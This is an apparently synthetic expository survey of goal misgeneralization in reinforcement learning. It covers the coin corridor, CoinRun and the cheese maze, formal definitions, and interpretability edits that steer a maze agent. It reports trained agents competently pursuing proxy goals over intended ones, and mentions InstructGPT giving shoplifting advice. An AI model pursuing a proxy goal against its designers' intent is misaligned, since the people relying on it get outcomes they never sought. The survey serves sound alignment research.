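# What determines whether reinforcement learning agents adopt the intended goal or a correlated proxy

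## How training can leave an agent's goal undecided

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. In the standard example, an agent in a video game earns reward for touching a coin, which is at the right-hand end of every training level. After training, the agent runs to the right-hand end even when the coin is somewhere else. The feedback was correct, but running to the right-hand end and fetching the coin earned the same reward throughout training.

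The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue and what the training reward is given for, which in this example is the coin. A *proxy* is a different goal, such as the right-hand end, whose pursuit earns about the same reward in training but not elsewhere. If the reward doesn't distinguish between the two, something else has to determine which one the agent adopts.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

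At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation of its environment, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. An episode runs from a starting state until something ends it, for instance when the agent touches the coin or runs out of time. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return.

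Many game environments generate a new level, meaning a layout and its objects, for each episode. Training also involves randomness, which a number called the seed fixes in advance. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), changing the seed changed both the network's initial weights and the set of training levels.

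Much of the experimental work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the network on it. Each update makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and less probable if they turned out worse. The expectation comes from the critic, a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given state; the policy is called the actor. PPO also clips its updates, so that once an action's probability has moved a set fraction from its old value, typically a fifth, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. This limits the damage one batch of experience can do to the policy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues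 (2022) gave the first empirical demonstration of the failure. Their actor and critic shared an image-processing network, which they trained by default for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

### A corridor with a coin

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It can step left or right. Entering the cell with the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In training, the coin is always in cell 10.

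Two policies solve this perfectly. "Get the coin" compares the agent's position with the coin's and steps towards the coin. "Go right" steps right whatever is on the screen. Each takes five steps and earns 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Varying the start does not distinguish them, because from cell *s* both policies need 10 − *s* steps and earn 0.99 to that power. Adding any number of levels of this sort would not distinguish them either, because the two policies take the same action in every state that training can produce. PPO learns from the actions taken and the rewards that followed, which are the same for both policies.

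When several goals fit the training data equally well, which one the agent learns depends on the random seed and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and training method to settle on some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues say that the training levels in their games don't fully specify how reward depends on states, so the agent will misgeneralize unless its inductive bias happens to match what the designers intended.

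Researchers on image classification had already built experiments around this problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy case in which a network learns to tell stars from moons, with every star at the top right or bottom left of its image and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on similar images but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the label. Shape was the intended solution, but nothing in the training images favoured it over location. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) makes the ambiguity deliberate. Colour, shape and size each predict the label in training, and test images then pair the colour of one class with the shape of another, so the network's answer shows which cue it relies on. Experiments on goal misgeneralization use the same design, with goals in place of cues. Researchers train an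 agent on deliberately ambiguous data and then test which goal it pursues.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define the intended objective, *R*, as the reward that designers use to train the agent, and the behavioural objective, *R′*, as the reward that the agent seems to optimize in a new environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent still acts capably in the new environment but earns low reward because it seems to optimize an *R′* different from *R*.

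*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a way to make "appearing to optimize" precise. It compares describing a system as a device, by a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, by the function it optimizes. A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

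Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system did in an episode. Langosco and colleagues define two probabilities for it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The top line is the agent mixture. For every candidate reward function R, it takes the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and averages these probabilities with prior weights η_agt(R). The device mixture does the same over fixed policies d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. Bayes' rule also gives each goal R a probability proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

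The test of the definition used a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate goals were the accessible squares plus the true goal, and the devices were tables mapping the type of cell ahead to a move. The calculation used four kinds of scripted path. A smaller negative logarithm means a more probable path.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training place; shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
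| Goal moved; shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; random steps unless the path crosses the familiar route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula identifies the incompetent path and classes the other three as goal-directed. Because the paths were scripted, this check provides no evidence about trained networks. The mixtures alone don't mark a path to the old place as a failure. That depends on the condition of low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as low. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the mixtures quickly become intractable in larger environments. For their video games, they instead watched the agents and proposed a plausible proxy.

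Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, start from the network's parameters instead. Suppose two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Inductive bias and random effects, such as the initial weights, determine which one training produces, and one of them may score very badly in the test. This can happen in any kind of misgeneralization. It is goal misgeneralization if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour fails to achieve that goal and achieves some other one. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if a little tuning would get it to do the task well. The definition covers any learning system, including language models, and does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

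The definitions differ in what capability they require of the agent. If the coin lies to the left, beyond a gap that the agent never learned to jump, and the agent runs right, Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent is goal-directed and its reward is low. Shah and colleagues would count it only if a little tuning could get the agent across the gap. Their definition is better for asking what goal an agent adopted, since an agent that could not have reached the coin reveals little about its goal by going elsewhere.

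### Wrong rewards and lost skills

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with reward misspecification, in which the reward function fails to express what the designers want. Suppose the designers of the corridor had rewarded the agent for entering cell 10 when they cared about the coin. An agent that ran right would then earn full reward on every test. Exploiting a misspecified reward is often called specification gaming. A misgeneralizing agent, by contrast, does badly *by the reward that trained it*. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in specification gaming as incorrect, and the feedback in goal misgeneralization as correct but consistent with more than one goal. Rewriting the reward function therefore fixes only specification gaming, while goal misgeneralization calls for different training situations or a different inductive bias.

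Outside toy environments, it can be hard to tell whether training left the goal undecided or rewarded the wrong one. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps training contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" and "be informative when it is harmless" earned about the same reward. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

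An agent can also fail to generalize by losing its competence. When Langosco and colleagues turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, so its behavior revealed no goal. They argue that this is the milder failure, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

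### Tests that separate the goals

A test has to put the agent where the two goals call for different actions. If the coin is moved to cell 2, an agent pursuing "get the coin" turns left and earns 0.99³, or about 0.970, while an agent pursuing "go right" walks to the far end and earns nothing. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets, so the regret of "go right" on this level is about 0.970. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call such a level "distinguishing" in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

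Moving the coin does not always show which goal the agent learned. With the coin in cell 8, an agent that ignores coins steps on it anyway and earns the same 0.970. If the coin is placed at random in any cell except the start, an agent that always goes right still collects it 50% of the time. An agent that sought the coin in only a fifth of levels and went right in the rest would collect it 60% of the time.

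Experimenters use invisible objects to measure this baseline, the rate at which an agent reaches an object by accident. Langosco and colleagues computed how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object in their small maze stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated an agent that reached one object first 80% of the time as completely preferring it. They measured competence separately, by episode length. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random agent took 96. Without measuring competence, an agent that could not find its way to an object could be mistaken for one with no preference.

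MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, express the same caution as a formula that scores a goal by how much better it predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. When cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, the mouse scores 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. When they enlarged the target region in a small grid, an optimal policy's score for that target fell, because reaching a goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it when the goal is easier to reach by accident.

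### Whether behaviour can fix a goal at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to inferring goals from behaviour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, cheese now but not later, or an end to hunger. If a goal is described by a list of conditions, adding another condition produces a different goal, which may also fit everything seen so far. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They do not think looking inside the network helps either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This experiment is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, the classifier may be at fault. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar worry about language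 models, where many attributions of beliefs may predict the same behaviour and there may be no fact about which is right.

An agent that turns left for the coin in cell 2 is not following the rule "go right", but it may still be pursuing yellow things, round things, or whatever ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that their own coin agent's run to the right would also fit the goal of reaching a tall wall, and they ran further experiments to distinguish moving right from reaching the wall.

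The reply is that a description of behaviour only has to predict that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues take this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. "It goes right" and "it goes to the coin" are then competing predictions about untested levels, and running the agent on those levels shows which is better. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, similarly define an agent's preferences as the share of 100 episodes in which it reaches one object before another. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that several interpretations can coexist if each predicts well, and they do not object to using goals as a heuristic if its assumptions are explicit.

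For any policy, one can invent a goal that consists of taking exactly the actions the policy takes, so judging goals by how well they predict behavior requires some constraint on them. MacDermott and colleagues allow goals over outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, but not goals over the actions themselves; penalizing complicated goals would be another way. They also suggest that a true goal should still predict behavior when the environment changes, while a spurious one predicts it only where the two goals correlate. The objection therefore applies to the unqualified claim that the agent's goal is the coin, but not to the claim that, over a stated range of levels, the coin predicts the agent's path better than the right-hand end does.

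### What might tip the balance

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions without which goal misgeneralization cannot arise. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail in a new setting. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the test. These conditions don't determine which goal the agent will learn. A varied enough set of corridors meets both, and would still meet both if every agent trained there went for the coin. Langosco and colleagues note that the conditions are also weak, because nearly every real problem needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Shah and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their framework shows only that both outcomes are possible. Predicting which one will occur requires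 something beyond these accounts, and the literature offers several candidates.

*Salience* is how easily a network detects and learns to use a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts reward. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily an image classifier can extract it from the input. A coin of a few pixels and a wall as tall as the screen may predict reward equally well but differ greatly in availability.

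*Simplicity* is a property of the rule more than of the feature. A rule is simple, or has low Kolmogorov complexity, if a short program can express it. "Go right" is about as short as a policy can be, and it needs no information about the coin. Simplicity and salience often go together, but a faint mark that always means "go here" has low salience and still supports a simple rule.

The *density of reward* is how often pursuing a goal brings reward along the way. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are denser than the intended goal. They draw a comparison with human evolution, which selected for descendants but produced creatures that care about food and love. Food is a denser goal than descendants because people eat far more often than they have children.

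The *distinguishing share*, α, is the fraction of training levels on which pursuing the proxy earns clearly less than pursuing the intended goal. In the corridor, α was zero. If the coin is in cell 2 in one training level out of a hundred, "get the coin" has an expected return of 0.951 and "go right" has 0.941, so the intended goal earns about 0.01 more. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a small difference affects what the network learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show when a nearly optimal policy can still pursue the proxy, but they explicitly exclude inductive bias from their theory.

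The other candidates are properties of the network and its training history. *Capacity* is the size of the network, and so the range of functions it can represent. *Training length* is the number of training steps, which may matter even after the return has stopped rising. *Earlier training* is whatever the network learned before the task in question. Brown and Young treat it as central, and frame the problem as predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from the sequence of tasks it was trained on. The last candidate is the *seed*. If two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different goals, then one trained agent is a single draw from a distribution, and comparing two training conditions takes many runs of each.

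## CoinRun: collect the coin or run to the right

The corridor with a coin is a simplified version of CoinRun, one of the video games that Langosco and colleagues used. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 time steps.

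The designers kept the game easy enough for existing algorithms to learn a nearly optimal policy for all levels, given enough levels and training time. This makes it useful for studying goals, because a fully trained agent that misses the coin probably had the skill to reach it.

### The agents and their training

Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels. The coin is worth 10 points and lies next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. They usually trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, or about 2,000 steps per level, which took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor.

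The network was a variant of IMPALA, an existing design for game-playing agents. The actor and the critic shared a stack of convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns. Langosco and colleagues left out the original design's memory component and showed the network one frame at a time, so the agent chose each action based only on what was on the screen at that moment. They set the discount factor at 0.999, which means a coin 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value and the agent has little incentive to hurry.

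### What happened when the coin moved

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They collected it mainly when they happened to run or jump into it.

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across ten seeds. Ten runs are enough to show that agents usually learn the proxy, but not that they always do. Even if one agent in four learned to fetch the coin, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did.

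Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory, and almost 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. Their agents, averaged over ten seeds, also learned to go to the end of the level. In videos the researchers chose to illustrate the failure, the agent dodges monsters, passes the coin and stays at the far end until time runs out, with no reward. The failure therefore does not depend on PPO or on a lack of memory. A shortage of levels does not explain it either, as the corridor example would lead one to expect.

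### Coins collected by accident

Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, which makes their success rates easy to misread. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate is not good evidence that it had half learned the intended goal.

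Armstrong and colleagues think the gap of 3.63 percentage points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level they watched, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it. They were mainly interested in a method in which a human picks the right reward from two candidates, and they used the trained agent as a comparison.

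This comparison cannot show whether the coin slightly attracted the agent, because the crude policy differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in goal. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline is more relevant because it gives the failure rate of an agent that ignores coins. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end failed less often than this baseline.

These agents may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin. Training would not have penalized it, because when the coin is always at the end, an agent that runs right and also veers towards coins gets as much reward as one that only runs right. Agents that die or get stuck on the way could also have lowered the rate, since Langosco and colleagues count goal misgeneralization only when the agent reaches the end without the coin.

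Shah and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they tested the same agent and changed only whether it could see the coin. Over 1,000 episodes, their fixed-coin agent earned nearly the same average reward either way, so that agent, at least, collected almost all its coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues used a different algorithm and network, so their agents may have been a little different, but they usually ran past the coin, so any attraction to it was weak.

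The success rates from these studies can't be compared directly. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues plotted, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the two teams used different baselines.

### Adding a few randomly placed coins

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from none to 20%. At 2%, the agents were already much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and higher shares reduced the failure further. The paper plots these results without giving exact values. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiments, Adam Shimi read the result as showing that 2% cut the frequency of the failure to a third.

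Fewer than 2% of training levels distinguished getting the coin from running right, because an agent that runs right collects many randomly placed coins anyway. Armstrong and colleagues' fixed-coin agent missed the coin in about 41% of its test levels. If the same rate held here, running right would have failed in at most about 0.8% of training levels, or some 800 out of 100,000. An agent that always ran right would then have lost, on average, no more than 0.08 of the 10 points available per training episode.

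Two features of the setup may help explain why such a small difference in average reward had such a large effect, though Langosco and colleagues tested neither. First, an agent that runs past the coin gets stuck at the end wall until the time limit. If an ordinary episode takes 100 steps and a stuck one takes 1,000, 0.8% of episodes could supply about 7% of the agent's experience. Second, the size of the error may matter. A critic that has learned to predict nearly full reward near the end of the level is badly wrong when none comes, and PPO then makes the preceding actions less probable.

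Shimi pointed out that capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, also became more frequent as the share of random coins rose. Shimi suggested that a few random coins might teach the network that running right is not enough before it has the skill to do anything better. Some of the measured drop in goal misgeneralization could therefore be due to agents dying more often, since an agent that dies before reaching the end no longer counts as pursuing the wrong goal. The two curves do not show how large this effect is, because capability was measured on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on the test levels.

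The replication by Shah and colleagues avoids this problem because they measured reward, which an agent can earn only by taking the coin. They varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of distinguishing levels. When they placed the coin at random within the last 20% of the level during training, the agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The coin would often have been short of the end, so far more than 2% of the training levels would have distinguished the two goals, but the coin positions covered only a small part of the level. An agent could have learned to run to the last fifth of the level and look for the coin there, which would have worked perfectly in training and failed in the test, but the agents did not learn that policy.

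In CoinRun, agents adopt the proxy when no evidence in training counts against it, but fairly slight evidence is enough to prevent this. The 2% figure should not be taken as a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined the same question in grid worlds with other training methods.

### What the actor and the critic had learned

To test whether the actor was heading for the tall wall at the end or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the actor's goal was to reach the wall, the agent should have stopped there or turned back. It ran through the wall in all 114 cases, so the actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. If the cases were independent, the true rate of stopping is very probably below 3%.

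Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's value estimates on 950 images and found that it gave high value to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Its proxy was therefore a location, which differed from the actor's proxy even though the two had trained on the same episodes and shared the same convolutional layers.

The corridor suggests why. With the coin in cell 10, the right action is the same in every cell, so an actor can act perfectly without detecting anything. The critic has to predict the return, which is about 0.951 in cell 5 and 0.99 in cell 9, so it needs some sign of how near the end is. In CoinRun, the return also depends on how many obstacles are still ahead, and a tall wall coming into view is good evidence that few are left. On this account, the actor and the critic learned different proxies because they had to produce different outputs. Nothing forced them to agree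 afterwards, because the agent does not use the critic when it chooses an action.

This complicates reading an agent's goal from its network. A researcher who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would wrongly predict what it does when the wall is permeable. Different parts of an agent may have learned different goals, and the actor's goal is the one that predicts behaviour.

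The earlier article *Understanding RL Vision* analysed a network trained on the ordinary CoinRun game and found that it seemed to attach value to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco found that the policy still ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere. When they applied the article's tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer contributed to the critic's estimate. One internal feature had clearly detected coins in the ordinary game, but in the new levels several features responded to coins, some of them to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

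These results raise the possibility that the network had learned to detect a coin only at the end of a level, next to a wall, and failed to register it elsewhere. If so, it ignored the coin partly because it did not perceive it. But the evidence is weak. Jacob Hilton, who had led the original analysis, replied that the network had been trained on an older version of the game with a slightly different screen, so the test levels differed more from its training levels than jbkjr and Langosco had realized. They had also used the test levels to choose which internal features to examine, and might have missed a coin feature that was still present but less active.

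Langosco and colleagues were cautious about a related method, which traces the critic's estimate back to individual pixels. It showed that the end wall mattered more than the coin, but could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. The tests with altered images and walls are more informative because each changes the network's input and measures the response.

### Whether moving right won because it is simple

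jbkjr and Langosco proposed an explanation for the actor's choice. The policy of going to the end is, in their words, "simple in terms of its action space", because it consists of moving as far right as possible. The published paper is vaguer, and says only that the proxy appears to be easier to learn.

The hypothesis has to be about a fairly small part of the policy. Whether an agent seeks the coin or runs to the right, it must jump over gaps and avoid monsters, and this is most of what the network learns. The two policies differ in how they steer when the path is clear, and only the coin-seeking policy has to find the coin on the screen to steer.

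The permeable wall supports this account. Two proxies would have worked in training, and the actor had the one that requires less perception. The crude policy of Armstrong and colleagues also shows how far an agent can get by moving right without any perception. Early in training, before the network can recognize anything, the actions that sometimes lead to a reward are those that move the character right, and PPO makes them more probable. By the time the network could learn to detect the coin, doing so may have added little reward.

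The simplicity of an action cannot explain why the critic valued the end of the level rather than the coin, because the critic outputs a number, not an action. The two predicted reward equally well in training, so salience is an obvious candidate, since the wall at the end of the level is far larger than the coin. If salience was enough to produce this result in the critic, it may also have contributed to the actor's behavior.

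Shimi raised a different doubt, based on a maze in which the same team trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. Going to a corner of a maze is considerably more complicated than always moving right, so the gap in simplicity between the proxy and the intended goal should be smaller there than in CoinRun. Shimi thought that with a smaller gap, an agent might need fewer examples to learn the intended goal. Yet in CoinRun, where the gap is potentially large, very few examples were enough. This suggests that a few examples can correct a proxy even when it is much simpler than the intended goal. It does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns what an agent learns when the training data fit both goals.

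Testing the explanation would require varying the simplicity of the actions separately from the visibility of the coin. Experimenters could mirror half of the training levels, so that the character sometimes starts on the right and has to go left. Running to the far end would still earn full reward, but the agent would have to work out from the screen which way to go. If simple actions were the cause, agents trained on mirrored levels should fetch a moved coin more often than agents trained on ordinary ones. Separately, experimenters could keep the original direction and enlarge the coin or shorten the wall. If agents then fetched the moved coin more often, that would suggest salience was a cause. Each condition would need many seeds and a measure of competence, since the mirrored game is also harder to learn.

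The CoinRun studies by Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Armstrong and colleagues varied where the coin was, how often it moved and, in the test, whether the agent could see it, but they always trained agents on levels that run from left to right. Simplicity is a reasonable guess for why the actor learned to move right, but the experiments therefore cannot separate this explanation from the coin's low visibility. The cheese maze removes part of the ambiguity, because an agent has to turn many times to reach the corner.

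## A maze with cheese in the corner: the object or the place

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment to demonstrate what was later called goal misgeneralization. An agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes, where there was always a green arrow, and would then be tested in a larger maze with the arrow away from the end. If it navigated the larger maze well but went to the arrow, it would have learned to seek an object when its designers meant a place. Hubinger's companion list, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, also suggested changing a network's inductive biases or capacity to see whether it learned different proxies.

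Langosco and colleagues built Hubinger's maze with the intended goal and the proxy swapped. Their agent is a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. In training the cheese was always in the top right corner, so going to the corner was a proxy for the intended goal of reaching the cheese. When they put the cheese at random spots, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The same agent would have counted as a success if the designers had wanted it to reach the corner, as in Hubinger's version.

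Reaching the corner takes many turns, so the simplicity of a rule like "go right" can't fully explain why agents learn places instead of objects. Another possible reason is that the cheese is hard to see. The agent sees a 25-by-25 grid as a 64-by-64-pixel image, so the cheese is only about two and a half pixels across.

### Widening the region where cheese appears

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in the top right corner, and varied the region's side length from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. They plot the results without giving exact values.

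Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same general pattern when they trained agents with regions up to size 10, for 75 million steps instead of 200 million. They also trained a second set of agents whose reward changed after two-thirds of training. The new reward came from a model of GPT-4's preferences between pairs of runs, collected in mazes with cheese anywhere, but the agents continued in their original mazes. This raised the test reward at seven region sizes, most of all at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, as expected, because a reward that favours cheese over the corner has no effect when both are in the same square. Nait El Barj and Sautory describe only one agent of each kind per size, so differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance.

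Widening the region where the cheese can appear provides a different kind of evidence from adding a few fully random levels, as in CoinRun. With a region of size 5, about 15 of the 25 squares are open, so the cheese is in the corner square in only about one maze in 15. An agent that walked to the corner square and waited there would usually earn nothing, so most training mazes are distinguishing levels for that proxy, in the sense of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who later built a grid-world version of the corner maze.

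An agent would do much better with another proxy, which is to head for the top right region and look for the cheese only once it gets there. This would earn nearly full return in every training maze, because the cheese is never far from the corner. The agent learns something from each maze about how to finish its route, but almost nothing about what to do when the cheese is on the other side of the maze. A few fully random levels would provide that information, though rarely. The share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy therefore depends on which proxy is being considered.

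The corner maze result is also less encouraging than that of the similar CoinRun experiment by Shah and colleagues, where training with coins in the last 20% of the level was enough. A region of size 5 spans 20% of the width of the largest mazes, yet agents trained with it still favoured the corner in many mazes. The two teams used different algorithms and networks, which may explain the difference. The layout may also matter, because a coin in CoinRun lies along the way to the end and takes only a small detour to fetch, while cheese down another branch of a maze requires the agent to turn away from the corner.

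### When the agent goes to the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated what such an agent had learned in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a region of size 5. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It went to the cheese in some mazes, towards the corner in others, and occasionally to neither.

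They looked for features of a maze that predicted the outcome. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually run together for a while, then split at what they call the decision square. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes with no decision square, where the agent has no choice, and mazes with cheese in the training region. This left 5,239 runs.

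The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of features, did better with three distances:

| Features used to predict the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
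| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each of the three distances grew. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. When the cheese was near the corner, as it was in the training mazes, the agent was more likely to leave the path to the corner to get it.

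If an agent maximized discounted reward, whether it pursued the cheese would depend on the number of steps to it, not the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues think that both influenced this network. They are confident about the number of steps. In one pair of mazes, they lengthened the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the network became far less likely to pursue the cheese. They are more cautious about the straight-line distance from the decision square, which has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps in these mazes, making the two effects hard to separate by regression.

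They also repeated the regression on the networks for other region sizes, with about 550 mazes for each. The networks for sizes 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 area. For every size from 3 to 15, the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was further from the corner or more steps from the decision square. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was less stable, vanishing at three sizes and reversing at one. There is only one network for each size, so these results can't show how much the choice between cheese and corner varies with the seed. But they suggest that the corner still had some influence at size 15, where the region covers more than a third of even the largest maze.

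### Finding the cheese inside the network

In CoinRun, it was unclear whether the network ignored a moved coin or failed to detect it. The maze network did detect the cheese. Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through it, which has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. Inspecting the channels by eye, they found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese.

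They tested these channels by copying their values from a run in one maze into a run in another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the copy should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the copy changed the most likely action at the decision square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place, and 40% of the time when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

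A second measurement gave weaker support. Copying from a maze with cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88%, averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, compared with 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place. For 11 other channels, chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Most squares offer no real choice of route, so the average could hide large changes at a few squares.

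The team could also redirect the agent by changing one of the 32,768 numbers in the layer. When they set a number in one of the channels to 5.5, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each step on the direct path to a target square. The geometric mean of these probabilities, averaged over the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The edits worked less well for targets far from the path to the top right corner, because the corner still attracted the agent.

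In another edit, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's values at the start of a maze with and without the cheese. They then left the cheese in the maze and subtracted the difference at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent substantially less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The edit seems mostly to hide cheese at one location, rather than weaken a general drive to seek it. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more, and the edit transferred to another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

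They built a similar edit for the corner by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached further into the top right. Adding this difference made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. The two edits together sometimes made the agent both ignore the cheese and go further into the corner. This suggests that the network's tendencies towards the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate.

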